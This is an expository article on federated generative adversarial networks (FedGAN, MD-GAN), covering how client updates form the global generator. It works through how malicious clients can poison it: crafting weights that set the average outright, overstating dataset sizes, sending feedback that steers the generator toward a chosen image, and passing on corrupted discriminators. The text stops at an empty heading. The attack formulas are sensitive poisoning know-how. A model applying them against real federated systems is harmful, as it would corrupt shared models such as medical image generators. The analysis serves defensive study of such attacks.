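# Federated generative adversarial networks: how client contributions form the global generator, and how malicious clients can corrupt it

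## What a federated GAN is and what its clients send

A federated generative adversarial network, or federated GAN, lets several parties train one generator of synthetic data without pooling their data. The parties, called clients (or workers in some papers), may be hospitals, companies or phones. Each client trains locally on its own data, and a central server combines what the clients send back. Many rounds of this produce a global generator, a neural network that turns random noise into, for example, images that resemble the clients' private ones. Because the server has little else to build the generator from, a client that sends something wrong, through a fault or on purpose, can change what the generator produces for everyone.

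Most federated GANs are still research systems, and many are medical. In *FedGAN*, Kamran, Hussain and colleagues (2025) trained a generator of retinal scans on about 10,000 images divided among clients that stood in for hospitals. The scans concern diabetic retinopathy, a cause of blindness, and the generator is meant to supply diagnostic models with images that privacy law makes hard to share. *Conditional GraphGANFed* (2026) applies the same idea to private collections of molecules. In *iGRAIL* (2026), healthcare institutions train a shared generator, and the system then builds a predictive model on augmented data. Errors in such a generator would pass into any models trained on its output, and might then affect patients.

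### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes random noise $z$ and returns a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the sample came from the real data. Both networks train on one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

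The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples high scores, the second when it gives generated samples low ones. Training alternates. The discriminator takes one or more gradient steps that raise $V$, using a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones; then the generator takes one step that lowers it. (Early in training the generated samples are so poor that the second term is almost flat, so in practice the generator usually maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which gives a stronger gradient.)

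Only the second term contains $G$, and that term contains no real data. Writing $\ell$ for the generator's loss and $x = G(z)$ for a generated sample, the chain rule gives the generator's gradient as a product:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_g} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta_g}$$

The first factor is the change in the loss when the pixels of the sample change, and computing it requires only the discriminator. The second is the change in the pixels when the generator's parameters $\theta_g$ change, and computing it requires only the generator. The generator therefore never receives a real image and learns about the data only through the discriminator's gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this a possible statistical advantage, since parts of the input are not copied directly into the generator's parameters. The split is also useful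 in a federated setting, because two different machines can compute the two factors.

It also means that whoever shapes the discriminator shapes the generator. For a fixed generator whose samples have distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)},$$

and against that discriminator the generator does best when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$, at which point $D^*$ is ½ everywhere. Nothing in the proof requires $p_{\text{data}}$ to be honest. If a tenth of the samples that the discriminator treats as real are forgeries, the ideal generator reproduces the mixture, forgeries included. That is a result for networks of unlimited capacity, and actual GAN training is a good deal messier, but it gives the direction of the pull.

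A plain GAN offers no say over which kind of sample comes out. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fixed this by feeding extra information $y$, typically a class label, to both networks:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x|y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z|y)))]$$

A conditional GAN trained on labelled handwritten digits can generate the digit that a given label specifies. Its discriminator scores the image and label together, so an attacker can corrupt the labels as well as the images. If a genuine image of a 3 is labelled 2, the discriminator learns that such pairs are real, and its gradients then push the generator towards drawing 3s when given the label 2.

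### A federated round

The federated half of the design comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who had phones in mind. At the start of a round the server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains that model on its own data for a few passes and sends back the resulting parameters. The server then takes a weighted mean, and the next round begins from there. This is federated averaging, or FedAvg:

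$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ denotes the parameters from client $k$, $n_k$ the number of examples that client holds, and $n$ the total. Whether averaging neural networks works can depend on their starting values. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit classifiers that had started from the same random values, the average performed better than either classifier, but averaging two that had started from different values gave a bad result. FedAvg relies on a shared starting point, since every client begins the round with the same model.

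The formula also gives a rough measure of a client's influence. If a client with a tenth of the data shifts a parameter, the global value moves by a tenth of that shift. But the formula doesn't limit the size of the shift, so the client can multiply it by ten before sending it and move the global value by the full original amount, unless the server caps or discards unusual updates.

The server cannot check a client's work by looking at the data, because federated learning keeps the data at the client. This rules out a standard defence. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that methods for removing poisoned examples from a training set generally need access to that set or to very similar data. The server can compare clients' updates with one another, but client datasets usually come from different distributions (such data is called heterogeneous, or non-IID). An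 unusual update may come from an attacker or from the only hospital that treats a rare disease, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) warns that anomaly detectors may struggle to distinguish the two.

### What a client can contribute

A GAN has two networks where an ordinary classifier has one, so what a client should send is less obvious. Designers have split the two networks between clients and server in several ways. Depending on the split, a client can send generator weights, gradients on generated samples, or a discriminator.

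Systems that send generator weights use FedAvg almost unchanged. Each client trains a complete GAN locally, and the server averages the generators. Many systems average the discriminators too, including Kamran and colleagues' FedGAN and an older, unrelated system of the same name (2020). Clients in *Conditional GraphGANFed* also upload a third network, a critic that estimates properties of each molecule. *FedGenSC* (2026), a system for wireless communication, keeps the discriminators at the clients and resets them every round, which is meant to make training more stable. Keeping the discriminators local seems to reduce quality only slightly. *Emerging Trends in Federated Learning* (Ji, Saravirta and colleagues, 2021) summarises experiments by Fan and Liu in which sharing both networks worked best and sharing only the generator came close. Sharing only the discriminator did much worse, hardly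 better than sharing nothing. Each client then still had its own generator, and these presumably drifted apart.

Clients can send gradients on generated samples, which relies on the chain rule above. In MD-GAN (Hardy, Le Merrer and Sericola, 2018), the server holds the only generator and sends generated images to the clients. Each client runs the images through its discriminator and returns the first factor, $\partial \ell/\partial x$, which describes how the loss would change with each pixel. The server computes the second factor itself and updates the generator.

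In the remaining arrangement, the clients supply discriminators and the server trains a generator against some combination of them. Clients can send their discriminators' weights. *A Distributed Generative AI Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Domain Environments under Data Sharing* (2025) describes one such design, in which FedAvg merges the discriminators of many edge devices every few epochs while the generator stays on the server. Alternatively, a client can keep the weights and send only the scores its discriminator gives to the server's samples.

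| The client sends | The server's step | Which network stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Generator weights | Averages the generators | The discriminator, at the client |
| Weights of both networks | Averages each network separately | Neither |
| Gradients on generated samples | Passes them back through its own generator | The generator, at the server; the server never receives a discriminator |
| Discriminator weights | Merges the discriminators and trains the generator against the result | The generator, if the server sends out samples rather than the network itself |
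| Discriminator outputs | Combines the scores into one | The generator, at the server; the discriminator, at the client |

These routes differ in how directly a client affects the generator. When the server averages clients' generator weights, the result is the global generator, so a bad contribution changes its parameters immediately. A bad gradient alters one update step. A bad discriminator changes the generator's training objective, so the damage appears only as the server continues training the generator against that discriminator.

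### What an attacker controls, knows and wants

The weakest attacker controls only a client's data. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, for instance by relabelling images, and the client trains on it normally. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the message itself and sends parameters or gradients that normal training would not produce. Data poisoning is in one sense a special case of model poisoning, since altered data leads to an altered message, but not every altered message can be produced by altering data. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of $\max(x,y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of data can make that gradient 50, but an attacker who writes the message directly can enter 50.

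Some attackers fall in between. In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026), the attacker can relabel samples and change the local training loop so that poisoned samples count several times, but cannot tamper with the resulting weights. Shah and Ghosh classify this as data poisoning, although strictly the reweighting already departs from normal training. The most general case is the Byzantine client, which may send anything, whether through malice or a fault. A defence that copes with Byzantine clients also covers every weaker case.

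How much the attacker knows depends partly on the design. If the server sends out the full model each round, anyone who controls a participating client can read all the parameters, or at least a slightly old copy of them. If the generator stays on the server, a client may receive only samples. An attack may need even less. The attacker in Shah and Ghosh needs to know only the architecture, the loss function and the set of labels, and does not use other clients' data or parameters.

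Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the literature is least realistic about the share of clients an attacker controls. Studies of untargeted attacks commonly assumed 20 to 50%. For Gboard, Google's phone keyboard with roughly a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could in practice control at most about 0.1% of clients in such systems for data poisoning, and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered a classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, only from 86.6% to 85.1%.

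Those ceilings fit federations of phones better than federations of hospitals. A federation of institutions has between two and a hundred clients, and usually all of them take part in every round, so one malicious client among ten is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the risk low here too. They found data poisoning ineffective in this setting even against plain averaging, and they argue that model poisoning is unlikely among organisations with contracts and professionally maintained software. But their experiments measured general loss of accuracy in classifiers, so they don't establish what one institution could do to a generator if it wanted one particular change.

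An untargeted attack is meant to cause general damage, which for a generator means noisy images or endless copies of the same one. A targeted attack is meant to make a specific change and leave the rest intact, so that nobody notices. Shah and Ghosh consider targeted attacks that make a generator draw the wrong class for one label and behave normally for all the others. The two kinds can overlap, since an attack on a feature that nearly every sample shares affects nearly all of the output.

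In some attacks on federated classifiers, a malicious client trains a GAN to imitate other clients' data and craft poisoned updates. This is a different subject from federated GANs, although Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues and many others discuss it under similar titles.

### FID and LPIPS

A classifier has an accuracy. A generator has no right answers to count, so researchers compare sets of images instead. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, an image-recognition network, and summarises the features of each set by a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The distance between the two summaries is

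$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. FID rises when images turn blurry and also when they lose variety, which makes it a reasonable alarm for general damage. It is a poor one for wrong labels, because the calculation never uses them. Suppose a conditional generator draws a 3 whenever the user asks for a 2, and a 2 whenever the user asks for a 3. Over equal numbers of requests the pooled set of images is just what it should be, and so is the FID.

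LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two images are by feeding both through a trained network and comparing the internal activations they produce. This tracks human judgements of similarity better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison does. A lower value means the images are more alike, which is good when a generated scan is supposed to match a particular real scan. But a very low average over pairs of the generator's own samples means that the generator has collapsed into producing nearly identical images.

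## FedGAN: averaging the clients' generators and discriminators

The simplest way to federate a GAN is to apply FedAvg to both of its networks. Hardy and colleagues did this to create FL-GAN, a baseline for MD-GAN. Each worker treats its generator and discriminator as a single object and trains the pair for a fixed number of epochs (passes through its data) before each round of averaging. Even though Hardy and colleagues assumed that every worker's data came from the same distribution, MD-GAN beat FL-GAN on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. In *Decentralized Learning of Generative Adversarial Networks from Non-iid Data*, Yonetani, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) read those results as a plain failure of the federated version.

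*FedGAN* (Rasouli, Sun and Rajagopal, 2020) uses nearly the same design, this time for clients whose data differ, and includes a convergence proof. From here on, "FedGAN" refers to this system, not the later retinal one of the same name.

### One round of FedGAN

Every client starts with the same generator parameters $\theta$ and the same discriminator parameters $w$. It then draws a batch of its own real samples, generates a batch of fake ones, and updates both networks:

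$$w^i_{n} = w^i_{n-1} + a_{n-1}\,\tilde g^i(\theta^i_{n-1}, w^i_{n-1}), \qquad \theta^i_{n} = \theta^i_{n-1} + b_{n-1}\,\tilde h^i(\theta^i_{n-1}, w^i_{n-1})$$

Here $i$ denotes the client and $n$ the step, $a$ and $b$ are the learning rates, and $\tilde g^i$ and $\tilde h^i$ are the update directions that the client estimates from its batch. After $K$ such steps, every client uploads both networks and the server computes

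$$w_n = \sum_j p_j\, w^j_n, \qquad \theta_n = \sum_j p_j\, \theta^j_n,$$

where $p_j$ is client $j$'s share of all the training data. The server broadcasts the two averages, each client overwrites its own networks with them, and the next $K$ steps begin.

The server in FedGAN does no training. Clients communicate with it only once every $K$ steps, whereas a design that keeps the generator at the server has to communicate at every training step. But each FedGAN client does roughly twice the computing, because it trains two networks instead of one.

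To test how large $K$ can get, Rasouli and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among five clients, two classes each, and raised $K$ from 10 to 6,000. The FID stayed close to that of a GAN with a central generator and constant communication, except in the tail of the curves. They left this gap for later work. They also trained FedGAN on celebrity faces, household electricity use and electric-car charging sessions. They had no accepted measure of realism for the electricity and charging data, so they clustered the real and generated profiles and compared the cluster centres by eye. Every client in these experiments was honest and took part in every round.

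### What the convergence proof assumes

The basic proof rests on five assumptions:

- The gradients change smoothly as the parameters change (they are Lipschitz, with constant $L$).
- The learning rates shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The random errors that come from using batches average out to zero.
- The parameters stay bounded.
- Each client's batch gradients have limited error ($\sigma_g$ for the discriminator, $\sigma_h$ for the generator), and its true discriminator gradient differs from the gradient on everyone's pooled data by at most $\mu_g$.

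Under these conditions, and with equal learning rates for the two networks, Rasouli and colleagues prove that the averaged parameters come to follow the same differential equation as a GAN trained on the pooled data. They note that the two systems may still end at different points. If the generator's learning rate shrinks faster than the discriminator's, they prove that FedGAN converges to an equilibrium, provided that a locally stable one exists and that the parameters eventually stay inside its region of attraction. They concede that nobody can verify that the parameters will stay in this region.

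The proof works by limiting how far a client can drift between broadcasts. If $m$ steps have passed since the last one, the expected distance between the client's networks and the point that pooled training would have reached is at most

$$\frac{\sigma_g+\mu_g+\sigma_h}{2L}\Big[(1+2aL)^{m}-1\Big].$$

The bound grows exponentially in $m$, so long stretches of local training are risky unless the learning rate is small. It also grows with $\mu_g$, which measures how much the clients' data differ.

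The generator has no matching $\mu_h$ because its gradient does not involve real data directly. Two clients with identical networks would therefore compute the same expected generator gradient even if one held images of cats and the other images of lorries. A client's data first changes its discriminator, which then changes the generator at the following step.

The guarantee depends on the bound on $\mu_g$, which holds for clients that train normally on data that are not too unusual. A Byzantine client can send parameters that did not come from gradient updates, so the theorem does not protect against such attackers.

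### Which network carries a client's influence

In *Federated Generative Adversarial Learning*, Fan and Liu (2020) found that sharing only the generator works almost as well as sharing both networks. They trained conditional GANs under four strategies. After each round, the server returned both averaged networks to the clients, only the generator, only the discriminator, or neither. To grade the generators, they counted how often a separately trained classifier's label for a generated image matched the requested one. They also computed what they called the Earth Mover's Distance, which is the classifier's average confidence in the correct label on real images minus the same average on generated ones.

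With two clients and similar data on MNIST, returning both networks or only the generator gave a score of around 0.99 and a distance of around 0.05. Returning only the discriminator, or nothing, gave scores of about 0.8 or lower and distances above 0.4. On CIFAR-10, returning both networks was clearly best, and returning only the generator came second, well ahead of the other two options.

Fan and Liu attribute the poor result of discriminator-only sharing to a mismatch in strength. The shared discriminator improves quickly because it draws on everyone's data, while each generator learns alone. The discriminator soon rejects almost everything, which leaves the generator little to learn from. Their algorithm suggests that the generators may also drift apart. Under all four strategies, clients upload both networks and the server averages both, so the strategies differ only in what the server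 sends back. Under discriminator-only sharing, the server never resets the clients' generators to common values before averaging them. McMahan and colleagues got poor results from this kind of average. Drift also fits the case where the server returned nothing, because the results were about as bad even though no client had an unusually strong discriminator.

A client's data enters through its discriminator, but its influence reaches the other clients through the generator. Keeping the discriminators private therefore doesn't stop a corrupted one from affecting other clients. The client that holds it trains its own generator against it, and that generator's weights go into the average. This risk applies to systems that share only the generator, including a medical one discussed later. Sharing both networks opens a second route, because the averaged discriminator trains every honest client's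 generator in the next round. Fan and Liu's clients were all honest, so their experiment shows which network carries useful information between clients. Harmful information can take the same path, but the experiment doesn't measure how strong its effect would be.

### A mean tolerates no arbitrary contribution

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that an attacker can do more than scale up its change to cancel the averaging: it can choose the server's result outright. Suppose the server combines vectors $V_1,\dots,V_n$ by any fixed weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ with non-zero weights, and the last client wants the result to be $U$. It sends

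$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\,U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\,V_i .$$

Multiplying by $\lambda_n$ and adding the other terms gives $U$. If nine clients each send the value 1 and a tenth wants the mean to be 5, it sends 41, since $(9+41)/10 = 5$. Adding honest clients doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can send a larger number.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other clients' vectors, which a real client rarely would. In FedGAN the attacker can estimate them well, because all honest clients start the round from the same broadcast parameters that the attacker receives, and late in training they change them only a little. If the attacker uses the broadcast parameters in place of the honest clients' actual ones, the new average differs from the attacker's target only by the weighted sum of the honest clients' changes in that round. The target could be a complete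 generator that the attacker trained elsewhere, with a matching discriminator.

Blanchard and colleagues wrote about gradients, but the algebra is the same for parameters. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) applies their warning to FedAvg with several local steps per round. Like much other work, it replaces the mean with a robust aggregation rule. In August 2026, however, Shah and Ghosh still described FedAvg as the canonical way to aggregate.

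A bad contribution does not have to be deliberate, either. Blanchard and colleagues count stalled processes among the possible causes of Byzantine failures. In their gradient setting, the server replaces a missing message with a vector of zeros, which only shortens that round's step. Replacing a client's missing parameters with zeros in FedGAN would be harmful. If one of ten equal clients crashed, every weight in the global generator would shrink by a tenth.

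Weights based on dataset size give a dishonest client even more influence. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) points out that clients report their own dataset sizes and that the server has no effective way to check them. Suppose ten clients hold 600 images each. If one of them claims 5,400, its weight rises from 10% to 50%, and if it claims 48,600, its weight rises to 90%.

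A large weight also makes the attack harder to detect. A client with a weight of 10% has to shift its own parameter by 10 to move the global one by 1, while a client with a weight of 90% has to shift it by only about 1.1, which may look like ordinary training. Shi and colleagues call this a weight attack and report that it performed well even against defences meant to filter out malicious updates.

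Counting attackers is therefore not enough to measure their strength when datasets differ in size. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) uses the larger of their share of the clients and their share of the samples, and its convergence result needs both to be small. Fan and Liu avoided the problem by giving every client the same weight, but a hospital with 50 scans then has as much influence as one with 5,000. Even without attackers, weighting clients by dataset size can skew the model towards a few heavy users who supply most of the data, as Ji and colleagues note.

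### How a bias carries over between rounds

FedGAN averages the clients' models every round and broadcasts the result, and all clients start the next round from that average. A constant bad contribution can therefore do more damage over several rounds than in one.

The following numbers are an illustration and not an experiment. Ten clients with equal weights train a generator that has a single parameter, whose correct value is 1. The global value starts there. In each round, honest training halves whatever error the broadcast contained. Nine clients are honest, and the tenth always returns 11, which is an error of 10. If $e_t$ is the global error after round $t$, then

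$$e_{t+1} = 0.9\cdot\frac{e_t}{2} + 0.1\cdot 10 = 0.45\,e_t + 1 .$$

In the first round the honest clients return 1 and the mean is 2, an error of 1.0. They start the second round from 2, halve the error and return 1.5. The tenth client sends 11 again, so the mean is 2.45. The error grows by less each round and levels off at $1/0.55 \approx 1.82$, where the honest clients' correction balances the new bias.

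| Global error after round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client returns 11 every round | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| The client returns 11 once, then stops | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 |

The attacker directly adds 1.0 to the error in every round. The other 0.82 comes from honest clients, who train correctly but from a corrupted starting point. If the attacker leaves or begins to train honestly, the error halves each round, so an error of 1.82 falls below 0.01 in eight rounds.

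More generally, let $\lambda$ be the attacker's weight, $b$ the error it sends, and $r$ the fraction of an error that survives a round of honest training. The long-run error is

$$e^* = \frac{\lambda b}{1-(1-\lambda)\,r}.$$

The error is 1.82 with $r = 0.5$, as above, and 5.3 with $r = 0.9$. With $r = 1$, honest training corrects nothing and the error is 10, so the global parameter ends at the attacker's own value even though nine in ten clients are honest. If the attacker also overstates its dataset size to get half the total weight, but changes nothing else, the error at $r = 0.5$ rises from 1.82 to 6.7.

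How strongly honest clients pull the generator back therefore matters as much as how many there are. In a real GAN, the pull would be weak where honest clients have no data that contradict the change, such as on a class that only the attacker holds. It would also weaken late in training because the learning rates shrink, as the convergence proof requires. Honest clients cannot correct a bad contribution made in the last round.

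The quick recovery in the table also depends on the simple model having only one equilibrium. A GAN can have several equilibria, or none that training will find, and Rasouli and colleagues' second theorem guarantees convergence only from within a region of attraction. A large enough push could move the networks out of that region, and honest training might then not return them to the same equilibrium.

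### Averaging weights is not mixing distributions

Honest clients can produce a bad average as well. The usual goal is a generator for the pooled data, which Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Training Federated GANs with Theoretical Guarantees*, write as a mixture:

$$p(x) = \sum_j \pi_j\, p_j(x),$$

where $p_j$ is the distribution of client $j$'s data and $\pi_j$ its share of the total. To draw from this mixture, one would pick a client at random in proportion to its share and then draw one of its samples. Averaging the weights of the clients' generators does something different.

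Averaging can produce a wrong generator even when no client is malicious. Suppose two clients train the generator $G(z) = \theta + 0.1z$, where $z$ is standard normal noise. One client's data cluster around −1 and the other's around +1, and each client trains until its own generator fits, which gives $\theta = -1$ for the first and $\theta = +1$ for the second. The mixture of the two distributions would put half of the samples near −1 and half near +1. The averaged generator has $\theta = 0$ and puts nearly all of them near 0, where neither client has any data.

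FedGAN can still work because its clients need not train that far before they synchronise. With $K = 1$, all clients start from the same $\theta$ and take one step, and the average of the results is

$$\sum_i p_i\,(\theta + b\,h^i) = \theta + b\sum_i p_i\,h^i ,$$

a single step along the average gradient. The same holds for the discriminator, so the server takes essentially the step that training on pooled data would take. (This is exact for plain gradient steps, and only approximate for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each client's gradient separately.) As $K$ grows, each client heads further towards its own optimum, and the average loses this meaning.

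A toy experiment by Rasouli and colleagues shows the difference. The real data are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the generator multiplies noise with the same distribution by $\theta$, so the correct value is again 1. Each of five clients holds a fifth of the interval. The discriminator, $\psi x^2$, can compare only average squared values, so it is easy to calculate the $\theta$ each client would learn alone: 1.4 for the two at the ends, 0.72 for their neighbours and 0.2 for the one in the middle. These five values average 0.89, whereas FedGAN reached 1 in every run, with $K$ between 1 and 50. FedGAN did similarly well on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, with two clusters per client and $K = 5$.

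In a larger experiment, long local training did serious damage. Ekblom, Listo Zec and Mogren (2022), in *EFFGAN*, gave 100 clients 600 images each from FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, with only two of the ten classes per client. They compared FedGAN with an ensemble that mixes the generators' outputs instead of averaging their weights. They first trained a global generator with FedAvg, then had a random selection of clients fine-tune it on their own data and send their versions back. The server picked one of these versions at random for each new sample. The table gives the best FID that each method reached.

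| Local epochs per round | FedGAN | Ensemble of client generators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 42.1 | 18.7 |
| 10 | 53.3 | 19.9 |
| 20 | 64.7 | 21.7 |
| 50 | 72.1 | 22.0 |

FedGAN's images became grey, blurred and repetitive as the number of local epochs rose. Ekblom and colleagues attribute this to client drift, in which the clients' parameters move too far apart for their average to be useful. More local epochs hardly affected the ensemble. On MNIST, FedGAN did well when each client had more than two classes, even beating a centrally trained GAN, so the failure requires very different data across clients as well as long local training.

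Fan and Liu saw a milder version of this problem. When clients had similar CIFAR-10 data, increasing the number of honest clients from two to six improved the generator's score from 0.428 to 0.456. When 90% of each class went to a single client, the same increase worsened the score from 0.37 to 0.31.

These results seem to conflict with Rasouli and colleagues' finding that FedGAN still worked with 6,000 local steps. Rasouli and colleagues used five clients, while Ekblom and colleagues used 100. Rasouli and colleagues also gave their networks class labels, which may have helped clients with different classes to change different parts of the generator. Neither paper isolates the cause of the difference. A FID that has more than tripled is not evidence of an attack, since honest clients can produce one if they have unusual data and train for too many local epochs.

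Mixing outputs would also limit what a malicious client can do. In an ensemble of 20 generators, one bad generator supplies about 5% of the samples. The attacker fully controls those samples but cannot alter the other 95% at that stage, however large the parameter values it sends. This protection covers only the final step, because Ekblom and colleagues' generators all begin as copies of a FedAvg model, which an attacker in the earlier rounds could have corrupted before fine-tuning.

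## MD-GAN: a server generator trained on client feedback, and clients without data

In MD-GAN, the generator stays at the server and clients only send feedback on its images, whereas FedGAN lets every client change the generator's parameters directly. Hardy and colleagues chose this design mainly so that clients would not have to train a generator. It also limits what a malicious client can do, though less than one might expect.

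### One iteration of MD-GAN

Suppose there are $N$ clients and the images travel in batches of $b$. One iteration has four steps:

1. The server generates $k$ batches of images, where $k$ is at most $N$, and sends each client two of them.
2. The client trains its discriminator for a few steps, using one of the two batches as the fake images and a batch of its own data as the real ones.
3. The client runs the other batch through its discriminator and computes how the generator's loss would change with each pixel of each image. It sends these derivatives to the server as its feedback.
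4. The server turns all the feedback into a gradient for the generator and takes one optimiser step.

The gradient for a single generator parameter $w_j$ is

$$\Delta w_j = \frac{1}{Nb}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ \sum_{x_i\in X_n} e_{n,i}\cdot\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial w_j},$$

where $X_n$ is the batch on which client $n$ gives feedback and $e_{n,i}$ is its feedback on image $x_i$, with one number per pixel. The server supplies $\partial x_i/\partial w_j$. For an image with a single pixel, feedback of −1 means that the loss would fall if the pixel were brighter. If raising $w_j$ slightly brightens the pixel by 0.2 times as much, the product is −0.2. The server steps against the gradient, so it raises $w_j$.

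MD-GAN clients send small, frequent messages. In Hardy and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, with ten clients and batches of ten images, each client sent 0.23 MB at a time, compared with 17.5 MB in FL-GAN, their version of FedAvg for GANs. Over a full run, an MD-GAN client sent feedback 50,000 times, while an FL-GAN client sent its networks 100 times. A malicious MD-GAN client can therefore act many more times, but with a smaller effect each time.

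The clients also exchange discriminators. After a set number of passes through its data, each client sends its discriminator's weights to another client chosen at random and continues training with the weights it receives. Without these swaps, a discriminator that trains too long on one small dataset begins to memorise it. Hardy and colleagues found that swapping improved the generator on MNIST when more than ten clients shared the data, though the gain in FID was marginal in one of their two set-ups.

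### Comparison with averaging, and a test with crashing clients

Even with similar data at every client, MD-GAN's advantage over FL-GAN depended on the networks and the dataset. With simple fully connected networks on MNIST, FL-GAN failed to converge, while MD-GAN did better than a single GAN trained on all the data. With convolutional networks, which suit images better, the two methods were nearly equal on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, MD-GAN had the higher Inception Score, which rewards varied, easily classified images. On larger celebrity photographs, split among five clients, the two methods had similar Inception Scores, and both had worse FIDs than the single GAN. Hardy and colleagues computed each score from only 500 generated images, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

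MD-GAN performs poorly when clients' data differ greatly. *A Distributed Generative AI Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Domain Environments under Data Sharing* compares it with FedGAN across 100 clients, using conditional GANs. The test trains a classifier only on generated images and measures its accuracy on real ones. When every client held a random share of MNIST, accuracy was 97.3% for FedGAN and 96.5% for MD-GAN. When half the clients held digits and the other half FashionMNIST clothing, FedGAN reached 87.6% on digits and 61.3% on clothing, while MD-GAN reached only 61.8% and 32.3%.

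In a harder version, some clients also lacked several classes. MD-GAN then reached 72.8% on clothing, better than FedGAN, but only 14.4% on digits, where guessing would give 10%. Its scores also fluctuated widely during training. A likely reason is that both datasets use the labels 0 to 9. For the label 3, half of the clients push the generator towards a digit and the other half towards a dress. All of these clients are honest, and the server has no basis for choosing between their feedback.

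Hardy and colleagues also simulated client crashes by removing one of ten clients, along with its data, every 5,000 iterations until none were left at iteration 50,000. The crashes had no significant effect on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, scores began to fall behind those of a run without crashes after the first client was removed, but they stayed comparable to the single GAN's until eight clients had crashed.

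A missing message is much less dangerous in MD-GAN than in FedGAN, because it weakens one step but does not change the generator's existing parameters. When a client crashes, the lasting harm is that training loses its data. A client that keeps sending useless feedback can do more harm than one that crashes, as the free-rider experiments below show.

### Where a client gains influence

An MD-GAN client cannot simply replace the generator, as a FedGAN client can. The server combines the client's feedback with derivatives it computes itself, so the feedback can move the generator only in directions that change the images in the client's batch. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a batch of ten images contains 30,720 pixel values and the generator has 628,110 parameters, so the client can produce only a small part of the possible updates in one iteration, whatever it sends. The client also never receives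 the generator's parameters, so it cannot work out exactly how its feedback will change them.

But it can still choose where to push. Suppose a malicious client wants the generator to produce a particular image $t$. For each image $x_i$ in its batch, it sends

$$e_i = c\,(x_i - t),$$

where $c$ is a positive number of its choice. This is the gradient of $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert x_i - t\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the two images multiplied by a constant. The server therefore trains the generator partly to satisfy the honest discriminators and partly to resemble $t$, and a larger $c$ gives more weight to $t$. The client needs no discriminator and no data except the one image. If the server also sends the labels of its images, the client could do this for a single label and send honest feedback on the rest. Nobody seems to have tested this attack on MD-GAN, but it follows directly from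 the update formula.

The server has no real images to check the feedback against. It can compare clients with one another only if several of them give feedback on the same generated images. With $k = N$, every client receives a different batch for feedback, so if one client's feedback looks strange, the server has no other feedback on the same images to compare it with. With $k = 1$, all clients receive the same batch, and the server can compare their feedback pixel by pixel.

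Hardy and colleagues discuss $k$ as a trade-off between the server's workload and the variety of the feedback. They tried $k = 1$ and $k = \lfloor\log N\rfloor$, and found that more batches gave better generators. But more batches also make a bad client harder to catch, because fewer clients give feedback on each one. With ten clients and logarithms to base 2, the second setting is $k = 3$, so three or four clients give feedback on each batch. The server could still compare their feedback to some extent, but two colluding clients in a group of three would be the majority.

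Swapping discriminators gives a bad client a second way to corrupt the generator. It may pass on an untrained or deliberately corrupted discriminator, and the honest client that receives it will then send bad feedback despite following the protocol. The damage should fade as the honest client trains the discriminator on its own real data, but the next swap may bring another bad one. Meanwhile, the bad client has received a good discriminator in exchange, which helps it look honest.

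Hardy and colleagues warned that clients might send manipulated feedback, and said that the effect on the final generator was unknown. They also suggested a faster version in which the server updates the generator each time one client's feedback arrives, instead of waiting for every client. Each update then uses only one client's feedback, so if that feedback is malicious, no honest feedback dilutes it in that update.

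### Reversed and oversized feedback

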